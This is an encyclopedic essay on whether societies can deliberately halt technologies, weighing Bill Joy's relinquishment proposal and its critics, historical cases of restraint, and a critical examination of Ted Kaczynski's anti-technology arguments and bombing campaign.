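# Can a society halt technological progress? The Unabomber's failure and the record of deliberate restraint

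## What it means to halt a technology

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that one could pursue and has some reason to want. Governments have tried it on weapons and power stations, and scientists on their own experiments, with very uneven results. Much of the present argument over whether it can work goes back to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy proposed that humanity give up parts of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics because they were too dangerous to pursue. The proposal surprised people because Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix and *Wired* had spent the 1990s promoting the digital economy.

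Joy's alarm began when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a personal computer would match the processing power of the human brain by about 2020. Joy was struck by a passage on whether people would keep control of intelligent machines, and then learned that it was written by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". He was a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. As Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society because he believed reform could not stop technology.

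A hostile reply, *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, stressed that Joy's article opens with a long quotation from Kaczynski's manifesto. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, when Joy's thesis was about something else.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, an October 1999 talk that he later expanded for *Wired*, Joy (2000) observed that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. He thought this made them much easier to control. The new technologies, he said, would be small and portable, and small groups could use them. The essay made the point more strongly, in a passage that Dixon quotes in *Manifest Technology* (2000): "Knowledge alone will enable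 the use of them." Joy called the prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy explained why he expected knowledge to be enough. Biology, nanotechnology and robotics were all becoming work that people do on computers. Biologists still needed the laboratory in 2000, but they dreamed of engineering genes by computation, and as that became possible, the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear.

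Self-replication made this worse. Someone has to set off a bomb, but a flu virus copies itself inside the people it infects and spreads from them to others. Joy feared that engineered organisms, tiny machines and eventually robots would spread the same way, so the damage could far exceed that of the first act. The extreme case was "gray goo", a mass of replicating machines that destroys the biosphere. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen. He also distrusted defences, because a defender against engineered viruses has to stop every one of them, including those nobody has seen before. He compared this to having a perfect immune system.

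Joy took the atomic scientists as his precedent. The Pugwash Conferences have brought scientists together to discuss arms control since 1957, which Joy thought was roughly fifteen years too late. Researchers in what he called the "rapture of discovery" do not notice that progress can take on a life of its own, and an arms race is very hard to end once it has begun, so the time to decide was before the devices existed. *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010) quotes his conclusion that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

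He gave much less detail on how to enforce this. The Register reported that he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection and a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, though its writer thought the regime impractical. He also wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work. He conceded to Walker that society lacked the institutions for such decisions and would have to develop them, while technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture.

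Joy feared these technologies because a small group could use them with little equipment and no rare materials, but the same features leave an inspector with very little to inspect. If knowledge alone is enough to use them, relinquishment has to limit what people know and publish. The nuclear precedent is a poor guide to that, because a nuclear program at least requires a state to build a plant.

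### The first replies

The futurist Max More attacked this weakness in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He pointed out that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and asked how anyone would keep every company, government and hidden group away from Joy's three fields. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and argued that enforcing it would create a dystopia. But the nuclear record also includes restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them.

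Kurzweil's own reply to Joy, *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), was friendlier. He accepted the dangers, and took some credit for bringing them to Joy's attention, but disputed how much technology to give up. Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all technology, and Joy wanted them to forgo broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous designs and leaves the field open. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a replicating machine has to fetch its replication instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them.

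He thought broad relinquishment would fail for several reasons. Miniaturisation was leading to nanotechnology, and many groups were working towards it for different ends, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. A company or nation that dropped out would be committing "economic suicide". Relinquishment would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. And a ban would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

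Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski at some length. In the quoted passage, Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are closely entangled, but disagreed with Kaczynski about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

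That agreement is hard to reconcile with his own proposal. If people can remove one dangerous design and keep the rest of nanotechnology, the system is not so unified. Fine-grained relinquishment is also the easiest kind to maintain. A firm that wants to sell nanoscale machines loses little by leaving out the ability to replicate in the wild, so a promise to leave it out is weak evidence about whether people can turn down something they badly want. The warning that work will go underground is a serious objection when a garage laboratory is enough, but a much weaker one when the work takes a factory, a large staff and years of funding.

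Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected Joy's remedy for nearly the opposite reason to Kurzweil, who was confident that he could see where technology was going. In the exchange of letters *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Dertouzos argued that people have repeatedly failed to judge where technologies are headed and should not give one up because of reasoning about its future.

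*Don't Count Society Out*, by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001), was the reply to Joy most relevant to history. It attributed his mistake to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Brown and Duguid argued that enthusiasts and pessimists share this view, and that both predict the future from the technology alone. Their first example was R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, who predicted in 1940 that uranium-235 would heat and light homes and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. In 2001 there were around 100.

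In their account, technology and society "co-evolve", each shaping the other. Courts, regulators, markets, professional bodies and protest movements redirect a technology while engineers are still working on it. The slowness of institutions, which innovators resent, can also act as a brake. The historian Alex Roland later took a similar view of military technology, saying that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes up his image.

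Their best evidence was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both sides had thought its advance inevitable. Soon European groups had put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way, protesters in India had attacked companies selling the seeds, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it turned up in other crops. One supporter told *The New York Times* in January 2001 that food biotechnology was dead. But opponents had closed some markets to the technology without stopping it. Modified plants already made up more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its maize, by the figures Joy himself had used.

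Two other parts of the reply are less convincing today. Langer's household reactor is a poor example of society restraining a technology, because nobody ever knew how to build one. Brown and Duguid were also reassured that computer science seemed almost as far as ever from producing a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Progress in AI has since made that judgement out of date, which removes one of their reasons for calm but does not affect their claim about institutions.

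### Several questions under one name

Kaczynski wanted to stop all technological progress. Joy wanted to stop parts of three fields, and Kurzweil only a few designs within one of them. Evidence about one of these aims is of little use in judging the others. Halts also differ in ways other than size.

A society can halt research on a technology, its development (making it work) or its deployment (using it at scale). Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 review of three case studies. The physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, stopped at development and never got past the design stage. Italy halted deployment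 when it banned nuclear power, which already worked and which neighbouring France uses heavily.

The stage at which a technology is halted matters a good deal to the people who have to live with the halt. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that a restraint regime should ideally let people keep running existing systems, since this reduces both material losses and political difficulty.

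However, the stages affect one another. AI Impacts describes how nuclear plants at first became cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high cost then discouraged further building. The feedback is more direct in geoengineering, where opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody can show it because there are so few experiments.

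It also matters whether people never start developing a technology or stop partway. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why developers drop AI systems, distinguishes the two and notes that researchers have paid little attention to either because both can end with a system that is never deployed.

Halts also differ in geographic reach. A scientific community can hold back across borders, because its members read and judge one another's work wherever they live, while a national law applies only within that country. A national law can still be useful. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that few countries are good at innovation, that the rest find it much easier to copy what already exists, and that regulation can therefore prevent an invention far more easily than its spread. On this argument, a halt in the leading country before anyone has succeeded is worth more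 than the same halt ten years later.

The vocabulary mostly concerns time and intention:

- A **delay** means only that a technology arrives later than it could have. Nobody need have intended it. Maas gives the case of mechanised sawmills in England, which investors avoided for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.
- A **moratorium** is an agreed stop that is meant to be temporary or subject to review.
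- A **ban** is a prohibition with legal force. It may carry an end date or none, and a later legislature can repeal it.
- **Relinquishment**, Joy's word, means giving up a technology or a line of research for good because it is too dangerous.

"Halt" can cover any of these except the accidental delay. Maas uses "restraint" in a narrower sense than the one defined at the start of this section, to mean a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely.

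*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a formal argument for temporary halts. It models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Using more is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays benefits that people are impatient to have. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the society learns bad news in the meantime. This partly answers Dertouzos, because if nobody can foresee where a technology leads, that is an argument against giving it up forever but can still be a reason to go slowly.

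The table sets out one case for each of the main combinations, all but the last from Maas and AI Impacts.

| What stops | Where | Case | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | One scientific field, across borders | Solar geoengineering | Open-ended |
| Development | One country | Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | Never built |
| Development | Many countries, each deciding for itself | Most nuclear weapons programmes | Varies by country |
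| Deployment | One country | Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns | About 250 years |
| Deployment | States bound by treaty | Weather control of the Vietnam War era | Open-ended |
| All technological progress | Everywhere | Kaczynski's aim; neither collection has a case | For good |

The claim that "you can't stop progress" is true of the last row, as far as anyone knows, but each row above it needs a separate answer.

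### How to judge whether a halt worked

A halt has worked to the extent that it changed what would otherwise have happened. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt. At the least, somebody must have been able to build the technology and somebody must have wanted it. Nobody was able to build Langer's typewriter-sized reactor, so restraint does not explain its absence.

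AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern about harms that would not have directly affected that actor. This excludes a firm that drops a product because it costs too much and an air force that cancels an aircraft because it would kill the crew.

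Many of the technologies in Maas's survey were held back for reasons other than danger. Conflicts of interest among the state elite ended the French hovertrain. Electric cars lost their American market in the early 1900s partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine. Bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet intercontinental missile force. Maas acknowledges that the reasons vary, and he uses such cases to show that technical feasibility was never the only thing deciding whether a technology got built. They are much weaker evidence that a society can refuse a technology because it is dangerous. The better evidence is the smaller number of cases where, he says, worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

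The size of the temptation is also hard to measure. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the benefits would be spread over the whole world, and no company could charge for them. Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much from the extra weeks. AI Impacts cannot tell whether the real temptation across its three cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and it calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. That doubt seems justified, because a society that forgoes a diffuse public benefit has not shown that it could stop a firm from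 pursuing a profit. AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of geoengineering or nuclear power.

Memory distorts the count in the other direction. People remember the dangerous weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the ones that nobody built. Maas argues that when people do recall an abandoned project, they usually assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. He adds, correctly, that the record of restraint is better than people living at the time often expected, but their expectations are not a reliable baseline. Experts in 1974 expected the United States to have 4,000 reactors. It got about 100, and it would be absurd to credit restraint with the other 3,900.

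Comparing neighbouring countries is usually a better guide to what a national decision can do. France and Italy had access to the same reactors, but Italy banned them. The difference in how much nuclear power the two countries use is at least a rough measure of the ban's effect, though they differ in other ways.

A halt does not have to be permanent to count as a success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that all important capabilities will eventually be obtained unless scientific effort effectively ceases. Even if he is right, delaying a weapon for forty years benefits the people who live during that time. A halt can also succeed and still be unwise. Restrictions on nuclear power worked, but AI Impacts estimates that in some countries they cause thousands of deaths and cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

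Joy's proposal shows how hard the test can be to apply. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, notes that the self-replicating nanomachines never came. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, worked on materials such as coatings and waterproof fabrics instead. Pethokoukis regrets this and suspects that fears like those Joy spread may have been part of the reason. If so, relinquishment happened more or less as Joy had asked, without a treaty or inspections. But Brown and Duguid had remarked in 2001 that nobody had laid out a detailed route from computer simulations of such machines to working ones, and Pethokoukis offers no evidence that anyone had found one and then chosen not to pursue it.

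## Why Kaczynski thought reform could not stop technology

Joy hoped that scientists and governments would agree to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Kaczynski had argued five years earlier that no such agreement could last. He made this argument in a manifesto of about 35,000 words, which *The Washington Post* printed in September 1995 after he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper published it. He signed it "FC", for Freedom Club, a group whose only member was Kaczynski himself. He extended the argument in *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How* (2016), which he wrote in prison.

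FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, numbers every paragraph but never sets the case against reform out step by step. Across the two texts it has five premises:

1. Each new technology looks attractive by itself, but together they take away people's freedom.
2. People can refuse a new technology at first. Later, society rearranges itself around the technology and they have to use it.
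3. Modern technology is one connected system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones.
4. A complex society cannot predict its own development, so nobody can steer it.
5. Groups that limit their own use of technology lose to groups that do not.

Kaczynski concluded that no reform could hold technology back permanently and that only a revolution could end it. The revolution would have to come when the industrial system was already in crisis.

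Kaczynski defined freedom as people's control, alone or in small groups, over the things their lives depend on. Political rights count for little under this definition. He wrote that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average a one-millionth share in making it.

### Where the ideas came from

Kaczynski borrowed much of this. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes a study by the political theorist Sean Fleming, who traced the manifesto to three academics: the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) draws on Kaczynski's prison letters and on copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin. Fleming used these papers to rule out some influences that commentators had guessed at. He found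 no sign, for example, that Kaczynski had read Oswald Spengler or the other German conservatives who attacked industrial civilisation.

Ellul supplied Kaczynski's account of technology. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is about what he called technique, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. An assembly line is a technique in this sense, and so is an advertising campaign or a way of running an office. Ellul argued that technique had come to dominate modern society, including its politics and personal relations. If people always adopt the most efficient method, their other wishes have little effect on what they adopt. Kaczynski likewise wrote that "technical necessity" guides the system whatever ideology its rulers profess. He later recalled his delight at finding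 an author who said what he had already been thinking.

Kaczynski drew on Morris and Seligman for his account of the harm technology does. He held that people need goals that take effort, and need to reach at least some of them. He called this the "power process". He argued that industry has made survival so easy that people turn instead to "surrogate activities" such as sport, moneymaking and scientific research, and that these could never fully satisfy them. Morris had already written of "survival-substitute activities". Seligman was known for his work on learned helplessness, in which animals or people who cannot control what happens to them stop trying.

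Kaczynski therefore makes two claims in the manifesto, that people cannot stop technology by choice and that they ought to want it stopped. Neither claim implies the other. A person could believe that technology is unstoppable and be glad of it, while Joy thought that people should stop some of it and still could. Kaczynski moves between the two claims without saying so, and many of his critics answer only one.

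Kaczynski took Ellul's diagnosis but added his own remedy, which Ellul did not share. Although the two men corresponded, Ellul "never became an anti-technology radical", according to an essayist quoted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023). Ellul belonged to the political left, which Kaczynski despised, and counted Marx among his main influences. Scholars often call him a Christian anarchist, and he rejected violence. Fleming found that when Kaczynski wrote the manifesto, he had read Ellul on technology, propaganda and revolution, but none of Ellul's books on anarchism.

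### Attractive one at a time

Kaczynski conceded that it would have been absurd to resist the telephone, and that electricity and indoor plumbing were just as hard to argue against. But he wrote that such advances had together put the average person's fate in the hands of politicians, executives and remote technicians. He compared this to a man whose stronger neighbour keeps demanding part of his land. Each time, they compromise on half of what the neighbour asked for, and eventually the neighbour owns all the land. He thought genetic engineering would go the same way. Few people would oppose a cure for a hereditary disease, but enough such improvements would turn human beings into engineered products.

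This describes a real difficulty for anyone who objects to technology in general. They must oppose a definite benefit now because of a combined effect that nobody has proposed. But the argument only works for technologies that look harmless when they arrive. Genetically modified crops and nuclear power both met strong opposition on their own account, and Joy feared engineered viruses for what they could do by themselves. People who want to halt a particular technology usually have one like these in mind, and Kaczynski's first premise has little force in such cases.

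Whether the total is a loss depends on one's values. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that Kaczynski answered this question with premises he never stated. Kaczynski admitted that "primitive man" was helpless against disease, but said that he could accept the risk stoically, since disease is part of nature and nobody's fault. He did not think people in industrial societies could accept their troubles the same way, because other people impose those troubles on them. So he worried about modern people's dependence on power plants, which can fail, but not about earlier people's dependence on rain, which can also fail. He also minded oppression by bureaucracies more than oppression by tribes.

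Kaczynski even discounted the freedom to leave. He acknowledged that no law stopped people from going to live in the wild, as he had done himself, but he thought the opportunity worthless because society had granted it. Moen concludes that industrial society could not have met this standard. If the harms that technology prevents do not count, then it has no benefits to weigh against the harms it causes, and the doubling of life expectancy since the late eighteenth century is irrelevant. Moen is right that the standard needs a defence and that Kaczynski gave none. This criticism removes most of his case for wanting technology stopped, but it does not address whether anyone could stop it, a question on which Moen concedes a good deal.

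Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputed the first premise, that technology reduces freedom, on different grounds. In The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right*, he agreed with Kaczynski that technology forms a self-perpetuating system with tendencies nobody chose. But he argued that people move towards technology to have more choices. Young people in the hills of Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia leave one-room huts much like Kaczynski's for the city, knowing they will give up family, community and clean air. Billions have decided that the exchange is worth it. Kelly thought Kaczynski had confused wide latitude among a few options with freedom.

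Migration is good but imperfect evidence of what people prefer. Someone who leaves a village after the school has closed and most of the other young people have gone is choosing between the city and what remains of the village. Kelly also has to assume that people who adopt one technology after another have weighed up their combined effects, which Kaczynski said they never do. Still, Kaczynski offers no comparable evidence for his own view. If Kelly is right, technology should be even harder to stop than Kaczynski believed, because most of the people he thought it had enslaved would oppose the attempt.

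### From optional to compulsory

Kaczynski's best example is the car. When cars first appeared, they took nothing away from people on foot. Nobody had to buy one, and anyone who did could travel faster and farther than before. As cars multiplied, governments had to regulate them, and drivers acquired licences, tests, registration, insurance and monthly payments. Homes, jobs and shops in cities then moved so far apart that most people could no longer walk between them and had to drive or take public transport. Even those who still walked had to keep stopping for traffic lights.

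He concluded from this that a technology people can at first take or leave "does not necessarily REMAIN optional". Individuals come to depend on it, and the economy depends on it even more, so the change is very hard to undo. He asked his readers to imagine what would happen if computers were eliminated. He therefore thought technological progress could go in only one direction unless the whole system collapsed.

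Kelly accepts this premise and adds examples. Sewage treatment, vaccination and traffic lights were once optional, and governments now enforce them. Each additional driver also makes it more necessary for others to drive. But he points out that the Amish and many individuals manage without particular technologies, although doing so takes extra effort.

The car example leaves out the role of government decisions. According to a review in boundary 2, the technology writer Paris Marx argues that government policy helped make society dependent on cars. Governments built interstate highways, encouraged suburbs and underfunded public transport, which over time remade cities to suit drivers. If so, governments could have acted differently at several points. More public transport would not have satisfied Kaczynski, who thought its passengers had even less control over their movements than drivers.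 He could also have answered that once most voters own cars, politicians will build roads for them.

That answer is plausible, but it makes the premise depend on timing. Voters defend a technology after they have organised their lives around it. Nobody's commute depends on an unbuilt machine, and when a government cancels a weapon at the design stage, only the people working on it risk losing a job or a pension. The car shows why people rarely give up a technology in mass use, but it is much less relevant to halting one during research or development.

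### One connected system

Kaczynski extended the medical example that Kurzweil quoted, arguing that medical progress would do harm even if people could have it without the rest of the technological system. If doctors found a cure for diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to the disease would survive and have children as often as anyone else. The genes would then spread, and he thought the only solution would be eugenics or the genetic engineering of human beings. A code of medical ethics would make matters worse, in his view, because it would let whoever wrote it impose their values on everyone else's genes. He thought the only code that could protect freedom was a complete ban on human genetic engineering, and he was sure that no technological society would keep such a ban because the temptation was too great.

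Kaczynski's diabetes argument fails even if we accept its premises. If a cure for diabetes exists, the spread of genes for the disease does not call for eugenics, because doctors can treat the people who have it. At most, later generations would depend more on the treatment.

The broader premise, that modern technologies depend on one another, is partly true, but the dependence is very uneven. Nearly everything in a modern hospital needs electricity, so a country that abolished electricity would lose the hospital too. Italy gave up nuclear power and its hospitals stayed open, because they could get electricity from other sources. A technology is hard to remove when many others are built on it, and fairly easy when there is a substitute or little else uses it. Kaczynski made a similar distinction. He was willing to keep "small-scale technology", such as water wheels and the work of blacksmiths,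 because a village could maintain it without outside help.

### Prediction and control

In the manifesto, Kaczynski argued from five "principles of history" that reform generally fails. By these principles, a small change to a long-term trend soon wears off, just as corruption returns after a clean-up campaign. A change large enough to last will alter the whole society in ways nobody can predict. Nor can anyone design a new society on paper and have it work as planned. He concluded that people do not rationally choose the form of their society.

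In his 2016 book he supported this with butterfly effects, in which a tiny difference in a complex system grows until it changes the whole system. He reasoned that control requires prediction, so societies "can never be subject to rational human control". Moen agrees with much of this. Nobody could have predicted that the printing press would set off the Reformation, or that the industrial revolution would give rise to Communism.

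However, control does not always require long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast by responding to the temperature as it changes. Inspectors can similarly hold a factory to a limit if they visit often enough. Italy kept its reactors shut without having to predict its society decades ahead. Kaczynski's argument counts against anyone who claims to plan the whole future of a society, but few people who want to ban a weapon or a drug claim that. He also allowed that people can predict what a change will do to their society when other societies have already gone through it with similar results. Much ordinary regulation relies on that kind of evidence.

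His principle about small changes is flawed in a different way, because no reform could refute it. He admitted that it was "almost a tautology". If a reform fades, it confirms the principle. If it lasts, he could say that it only pushed society further in the direction it was already going. He argued this about the American Revolution, since Britain and its other English-speaking colonies also ended up with representative government. If a reform lasted and reversed a trend, it would count as a revolution, since he said that a revolution need not involve an armed uprising. He described the principles as rules of thumb with exceptions, but such rules are a weak basis for saying that reform can never work.

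### Self-propagating systems

His last premise does not have this fault, and he came to it gradually. In the manifesto he remarked that a small business often has to adopt new technology to remain competitive, and that nationalism promotes technology because nations compete. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011), he turned these remarks into a theory of "self-propagating systems", which tend to promote their own survival and propagation, either by growing in size or power or by giving rise to new systems that share some of their traits. Organisms, wolf packs and beehives are examples, but the systems that mattered to him were human groups such as nations and corporations.

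In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he applied natural selection to these groups. In the short term, selection favours those that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences. A group that holds back for the sake of the distant future loses power to its rivals before that future arrives. He argued, for example, that a country that burns fossil fuels will tend to outgrow one that uses only renewable energy, and that the second country's restraint leaves more fuel for the first. Distance once confined such contests to a region, but modern transport and communications have extended them to the whole planet. Kaczynski expected a few global powers to fight until they had wrecked the biosphere.

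With this theory, Kaczynski withdrew a concession he had made in 1995. The manifesto allows that people may one day solve environmental problems by a rational plan, because solving them is in the system's long-term interest. He denied only that the system had any such interest in preserving freedom. By that reasoning, a society might well restrain a technology that threatened its survival, and the dangers that worried Joy are of this kind. But if selection removes every group that considers the long term, as the 2016 book argues, even a danger to everyone will not stop the competition. Of the five premises, only this one would rule out Joy's proposal if it were true.

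Moen accepts that technological progress is an arms race, in which a group that abstains gives others an advantage, but he calls this a coordination problem, which leaves open whether the parties can solve it. Kaczynski explains why one group is likely to suffer if it holds back alone. If all the main rivals hold back together, none of them falls behind. Kaczynski himself forecasts a world with a few global powers, which makes this somewhat easier to imagine, since they can watch and bargain with one another in a way that thousands of small competitors cannot. They may still cheat, but natural selection does not settle this in advance, because it depends on how much they could gain and how soon the others would notice.

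### Why he preferred revolution

Kaczynski had further reasons for thinking that any barrier to technology would eventually fail. Laws, institutions, customs and ethical codes all change or break down in time, but an invention remains available for as long as the civilisation lasts. He also argued that scientists keep working because they expect a reward, while their opponents relax after a victory because they work only to prevent a loss. New threats to freedom also arrive from so many directions at once that people who try to resist them all become exhausted and apathetic.

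These remarks about protest movements are shrewd, but a restriction does not have to rely on protesters once it is law. Officials are paid to enforce it, and it is up to its opponents to get it repealed. Kaczynski also set an extremely demanding standard when he wrote that no social arrangement could give "permanent protection". By that standard, the Tokugawa shoguns' restraint on firearms failed because it ended after about 250 years. Even if he is right that every barrier eventually falls, a barrier may last as long as the people who created it could reasonably have hoped.

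Kaczynski thought revolution would be easier than reform. He argued that few people would devote their lives to restricting genetic engineering, but that a movement promising a whole new world could inspire great sacrifices, as the French and Russian revolutions did. He thought the time to act would be when economic, environmental and psychological stresses had weakened the system. Returning to his example of the two neighbours, he said that if the strong one fell ill, the weak one would be a fool to only take back his land and let the other recover.

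The revolutions he cites show that people will endure hardship for a cause, but not that a revolution can reverse the growth of technology. The Bolsheviks, for example, industrialised Russia as fast as they could. In the 2016 book he claimed that his revolution would have two advantages over the socialist ones. Destroying technology was a simple aim with a clear test of success, he said, and nobody could reverse the result because the tools would be gone. In his plan, a small, committed group would bring down the system in the United States, and the economic shock would give revolutionaries in other countries their opportunity.

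Kaczynski's premises count against his own plan for revolution. If nobody can foresee or steer the development of a society, nobody can foresee or steer what follows its collapse. He wrote in the manifesto that revolutions bring changes their makers neither expected nor wanted. His best defence is that destruction takes less foresight than construction, since a person can smash a clock without knowing how it works. But for his plan to work, the collapse would have to spread to every industrial country, and no surviving group could be allowed to rebuild. He also recommended that the revolutionaries use modern technology to gain the upper hand, and expected them to give it up after they had won.

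His theory of competition counts against all of this. A country that kept its factories, or a faction that kept its weapons, would dominate those without them. Fleming notes that Kaczynski considered the foreign threat in 1995 and dismissed it. He suggested that industrial systems run by dictators, among which he named China, might even be preferable because they were inefficient and more likely to break down. China's growth since then makes that forecast look poor.

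According to Moen, making the change irreversible would require revolutionaries to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education, in every country at about the same time. In a prison interview that Kelly quotes, Kaczynski acknowledged that working for the collapse of the system would in effect kill a lot of people, because farms would have no fuel, spare parts or fertiliser.

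Kaczynski was so sceptical about planning that it is hard to believe he expected this plan to succeed, and Moen suspects that he did not need to expect success to pursue it. Kaczynski thought that industrial society would either drive humanity extinct or leave people living like domestic animals, and he saw almost nothing in it worth keeping. For someone who believes that, even a very small chance of escape justifies any amount of suffering. Moen compares the plan to an attempt to break out of a concentration camp.

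## The bombing campaign and what it achieved

Kaczynski had been attacking people for 17 years when newspapers printed his case for revolution. He worked alone from a one-room cabin in Montana. The FBI called the case UNABOM because the early victims had ties to universities or airlines, as Barnett (2015) explains in *20 Years Later*, a study of the manifesto's rhetoric.

### The victims

Kaczynski killed three men. Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental shop in Sacramento, died in December 1985. Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, died at his home in New Jersey in December 1994. Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, a timber industry group, was killed in Sacramento in April 1995 by a parcel bomb addressed to his predecessor.

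None of the three men killed developed technology, so their deaths could not have slowed progress even if killing inventors could. Scrutton rented out computers that other people had designed, Mosser worked in advertising and public relations, and Murray represented the timber industry.

The 23 people Kaczynski injured included students, a university secretary, the president of an airline and several researchers. In 1979 he also tried to bring down an airliner whose passengers he knew nothing about. The pilots landed it safely, and twelve people needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

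Several of the researchers Kaczynski injured continued their research despite lasting harm. His bombs severely injured Charles Epstein, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, and David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, two days apart in June 1993. Epstein went back to studying Down syndrome and later served as president of the American Society of Human Genetics. Gelernter, whose right hand and eye never fully recovered, helped develop Lifestreams, software that keeps all of a person's documents in a single chronological stream. John Hauser, a graduate student at Berkeley and an Air Force pilot, had hoped to become an astronaut. His injuries in 1985 ended that hope, but he became a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Colorado.

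The publication of the manifesto in September 1995 led to Ted Kaczynski's capture. His brother David's wife, Linda Patrik, already suspected him, and when David read the text he recognised Ted's ideas and turns of phrase. David went to the authorities, and FBI agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. He had evaded them for almost 18 years. He accepted a plea bargain, and in 1998 a judge sentenced him to life in prison without parole. The prison service moved him to a federal medical centre in North Carolina in 2021 because of ill health, according to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022). He died there in June 2023, aged 81.

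### Revenge or a plan

Kaczynski's journal makes it less certain that the campaign was a failed attempt to stop technology. On 6 April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge" and added, "I do not expect to accomplish anything by it."

Prosecutors quoted this entry in 1998 to argue that his ideology was a cover for hatred. His lawyers, over his strong objections, argued that he was mentally ill, and a psychiatrist working for them gave a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia. Both sides therefore attributed the bombings to his psychology and treated his politics as irrelevant.

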